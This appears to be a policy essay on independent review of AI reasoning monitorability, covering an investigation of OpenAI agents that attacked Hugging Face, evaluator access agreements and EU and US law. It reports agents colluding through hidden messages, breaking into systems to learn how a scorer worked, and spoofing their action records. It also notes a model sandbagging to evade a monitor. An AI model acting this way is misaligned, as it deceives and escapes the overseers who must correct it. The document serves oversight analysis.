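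In the dispute over recurrent depth, outsiders lacked basic facts about the model. Critics relied on a leak, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied with a ratio that nobody outside the company could check. An assessor with access to the code could have established how many layers the model repeats, how many times it repeats them, and whether that number varies from token to token. Finding out how much the design contributed to Astra's ability to work without written reasoning would have required further experiments, but the public argument would at least have started from agreed facts.

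Outside testing helps less if it ends before the developer has finished changing the system. UK AISI could not properly test whether the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. This case concerned jailbreaks, but a developer could also alter a model's reasoning after an assessor had measured its monitorability.

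### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face agents

Outsiders have had one unusually good opportunity to use raw reasoning in an investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises on about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought.

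OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems it later used for Astra's honeypot test. An agent proves it has solved a problem by retrieving a secret string called a flag. Some problems were accidentally impossible to solve, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, and about 700 joined the attack.

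The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, so they did not need to steal answers. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in an unintended way, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check. Some of the agents' messages also referred to the supposed check, but in jargon that is hard to follow without the accompanying reasoning.

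The reasoning also helped the investigators understand false entries in the record of actions. Some agents learned to replace part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer executed another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained such entries. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". The agent then noted in its chain of thought that the spoof had worked. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too.

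This matters for OpenAI's argument that it can still monitor Astra because its monitors have access to actions as well as reasoning. If an agent can falsify the record of its actions, its reasoning becomes an important check on that record. The false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and setting them up left traces in the transcripts. An agent with more control over its reasoning might not have commented on them.

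The investigators had the raw text but found it hard to understand. They at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the copy of Sol that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

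OpenAI also controlled what the team could see. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The team then picked 100 messages at random, traced each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. An assessor who receives only a company's selection of examples cannot do this kind of check.

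The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so the team paraphrased others. Even so, the public learned far more about the agents' motives than it could have from a list of their commands.

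### Objections to outside review

The most common objection is that reviewers may learn trade secrets. Raw reasoning can reveal how a company trains its models, and a competitor could train its own model on the text. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared such leaks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

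A company can reduce this risk by keeping the text on its own equipment. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11, 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their work devices never left the premises. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

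Companies have also shared raw reasoning under less restrictive conditions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. OpenAI later let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning through an API. In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public post (METR, 2026).

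Such approval protects secrets, but it can also hide how much information is missing. After the test of OpenAI's monitors, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. It would be better to let assessors say that a redaction affects their conclusions, even when they cannot reveal the missing information. Monitorability findings should be easier to publish than most, because catch rates, false-alarm rates and sample sizes don't reveal any reasoning that a competitor could copy.

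Assessors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees a test can train its model to pass it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on an evaluation in which Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Similar methods could help keep a common monitorability test useful for several generations of models.

Another objection is that too few people can do this work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six researchers cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is right about a general audit, but a small team could still rerun a fixed set of monitorability tests with its own monitor, read a sample of the transcripts and check whether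 graders had access to the reasoning. It would have to state that it had checked only those things. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance, which could help readers distinguish a narrow check from a thorough one.

Review also takes time, and a company that waits for it may lose customers. Shortening the review is a poor solution. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days to test Astra and could not draw firm conclusions about its alignment. Embedded evaluators could avoid much of the delay by testing versions of a model during training, while the developer can still change the training.

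The hardest objection to answer is that assessors depend on the companies they assess. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 in free API credits. It has raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from any particular developer, but it does need access. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is helpful, but a reader can't know what they would have written if the law had required OpenAI to let them in.

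Companies could reduce this dependence by letting an outside body choose the assessors, or by agreeing in advance that they cannot end an assessment because of its findings. Such terms would not make assessors fully independent, but they would be better than letting the company being assessed decide each time who may return.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay, and the company committed to admitting them. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they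 would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the withheld information. These terms are much better than those for METR's test of OpenAI's monitors.

METR is so far the only group with this level of access. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

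Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits to METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information. METR could therefore measure whether a Claude model had become better at working without a chain of thought, but might not be able to tell whether a design change was responsible. If Anthropic adopted recurrent depth, a review under these terms might not settle a dispute like the one that followed Astra.

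METR has examined two other parts of Anthropic's case that bear on monitoring. In March 2026, it reported on a three-week test of some of Anthropic's internal agent monitors, in which a staff member found several new vulnerabilities. On October 20, it published a review of the August Risk Report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its review of the section on automated research followed separately in November. The misalignment argument has therefore had an outside review, but Anthropic still decides whether to release a model.

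### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Transluce is a research lab that develops ways to examine AI systems, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. OpenAI says that, depending on what each assessment needs, assessors may get model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The terms differ considerably:

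| Assessor | Main task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope; a broader assessment of monitors is not yet final |
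| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training | Findings primarily for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's work bears most directly on monitorability. thezvi quotes the four claims it will assess:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
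2. Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The evidence for the third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If monitors have found no attempts in internal use, this is reassuring only to the extent that they would have noticed one. Suppose a model attempts subversion in a share p of its runs, the monitor's recall is r, and the monitor flags nothing in n runs. The probability of this happening is

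(1 − p × r)^n ≈ e^(−n × p × r)

This falls to 5% when p is about 3 / (n × r). With 100,000 runs and a recall of 90%, an assessor could be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 30,000. With a recall of 10%, the assessor could be equally confident only that the rate is below about one in 3,300. A recall that low is realistic for some behaviour, since a specialised CoT-only monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's sandbagging when evaluators told the model to avoid detection.

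The calculation optimistically assumes that every attempt is equally easy to detect. If a model hides only its most serious attempts, even a high average recall would be misleading. Apollo will therefore need to report recall separately for different kinds of subversion, and for models that have information about the monitor. It should also report whether detection depended on the reasoning or would have been possible from the actions alone.

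Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, including detectability. Each will cover methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Information from conversations has stricter rules. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This helps prevent undisclosed omissions, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can still withhold access on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual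 property.

### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access", but the November agreements do not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

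OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, described the access as deep and directed at the most important safety claims. An assessor can measure a monitor's recall without seeing every internal message, so narrow access may be enough for some of the planned work.

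It is much less suited to finding problems that nobody has told the assessor about. For example, a company might discard a monitorability test after a bad result, or staff might suspect that a grader can read the reasoning. An outsider could learn of this from a chance conversation or an internal message, but might not know to request the relevant file. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, such as the limit on worsening monitoring that it promised with Astra.

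OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The planned follow-up with Transluce may be more relevant to releases because it would include information on how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. It would last about eight weeks in early 2027.

Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 joint paper, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retract quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him, his co-author Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI later said there had been a larger breach of trust but, as Wiblin notes, did not say exactly what it was. The dismissals could make other employees more cautious about speaking to assessors, though they do not show that OpenAI punished cooperation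 with them.

The agreements are still an improvement, because OpenAI has let outsiders examine a claim about detectable reasoning that it had previously supported only with its own tests. But the terms are less open than Anthropic's. If the unconfirmed account is right, OpenAI's earlier restriction on UK AISI would also have made it harder for outsiders to compare monitors.

### What the European rules require

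The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the clearest power over a model's release. Since August 2, 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

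The Act does not require readable reasoning. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to help demonstrate compliance. Its chapter on safety and security lists methods for achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among examples of emerging safeguards, but does not oblige a company to use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

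Signatories must also arrange outside evaluations before release, unless the model is similar to or safer than one they have already shown to be safe, or they cannot find qualified evaluators. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators access to the most capable version of the model and, where available, its chains of thought. This could help outsiders test monitorability, although the Code leaves unclear how much access is adequate.

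Signatories have to assess loss of control, among other risks, and they promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. A serious fall in monitorability could therefore affect a release if a company's safety argument depended on monitors. However, the company is the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable, and the Commission does not approve each model in advance.

### State laws and the White House Accord

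California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, and how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When developers release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to commission an outside audit or publish a monitorability score.

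Developers must also report certain safety incidents to the state, including when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not apply if the deception happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Astra's evasions under instruction would therefore probably not count, but a similar evasion during real work might.

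SB 53 could still make a voluntary limit enforceable. If OpenAI put a minimum monitorability score in its published framework and then released a model below it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI could avoid the penalty by changing the framework first, but it would have to publish and justify the change. The fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the publicity might matter more.

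New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this prohibition and brought the act much closer to California's law, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. The act does not set a standard for how readable a model's reasoning must be.

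Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which Wiblin groups with those of California and New York. Whether any state's audit would reveal a monitorability problem depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework would have little to enforce if that framework contains no monitorability threshold. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks contain no such threshold, and OpenAI had not published one by December 1.

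California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal to let state-approved private organisations certify AI systems. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. A certifier could have required monitorability, but certification was voluntary, so a developer could still have released an uncertified model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is not legally enforceable, so it cannot stop a release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November agreements support its Accord commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls.

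OpenAI took on additional obligations when it converted into a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, highlights one that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured, which requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. The attorneys general could have grounds to object if, for fear of losing customers, directors released a model they considered too hard to monitor. However, the attorneys general would have to prove why the directors acted, and the obligation does not define how much monitoring is enough.

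California also sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general described as 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. The case could lead to stronger safeguards, but a lawsuit about past incidents is a slow way to judge whether a new model's reasoning is readable enough.

### Could anyone stop a release over monitorability?

Pachocki has called for widely mandated safety bars, but none of these measures yet sets one for monitorability. The European Commission has the strongest direct power, but to use it, the Commission would have to connect the loss of monitoring to a systemic risk that the developer had failed to control. A developer could answer, as OpenAI did for Astra, that the model is better aligned and that full-context monitors still catch open sabotage. The Commission's experts would then need enough access to test those claims.

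A draft federal bill could make state intervention harder. Wiblin, a strong critic of the draft, reports that Anthropic had circulated it privately. The bill would prevent states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Its list of powers that states would lose also includes halting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, although a drafting gap in the leaked text would apparently let them keep that power.

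Under the draft, the federal government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

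Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the proposal, and Amodei conceded the company could have handled it better. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving a hostile administration broad discretion. The company has said it will revise the language on state powers so that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but Wiblin sees no sign that states would keep the power to halt a model themselves.

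The proposed test is especially unsuited to a fall in monitorability, because the government may then have less evidence about what the model would or could do. It would therefore struggle to explain how and when the model might cause a catastrophe, even if the developer could no longer detect preparations for one. Requiring the developer to show that its monitors work would put the burden of proof on the party with access to the evidence.
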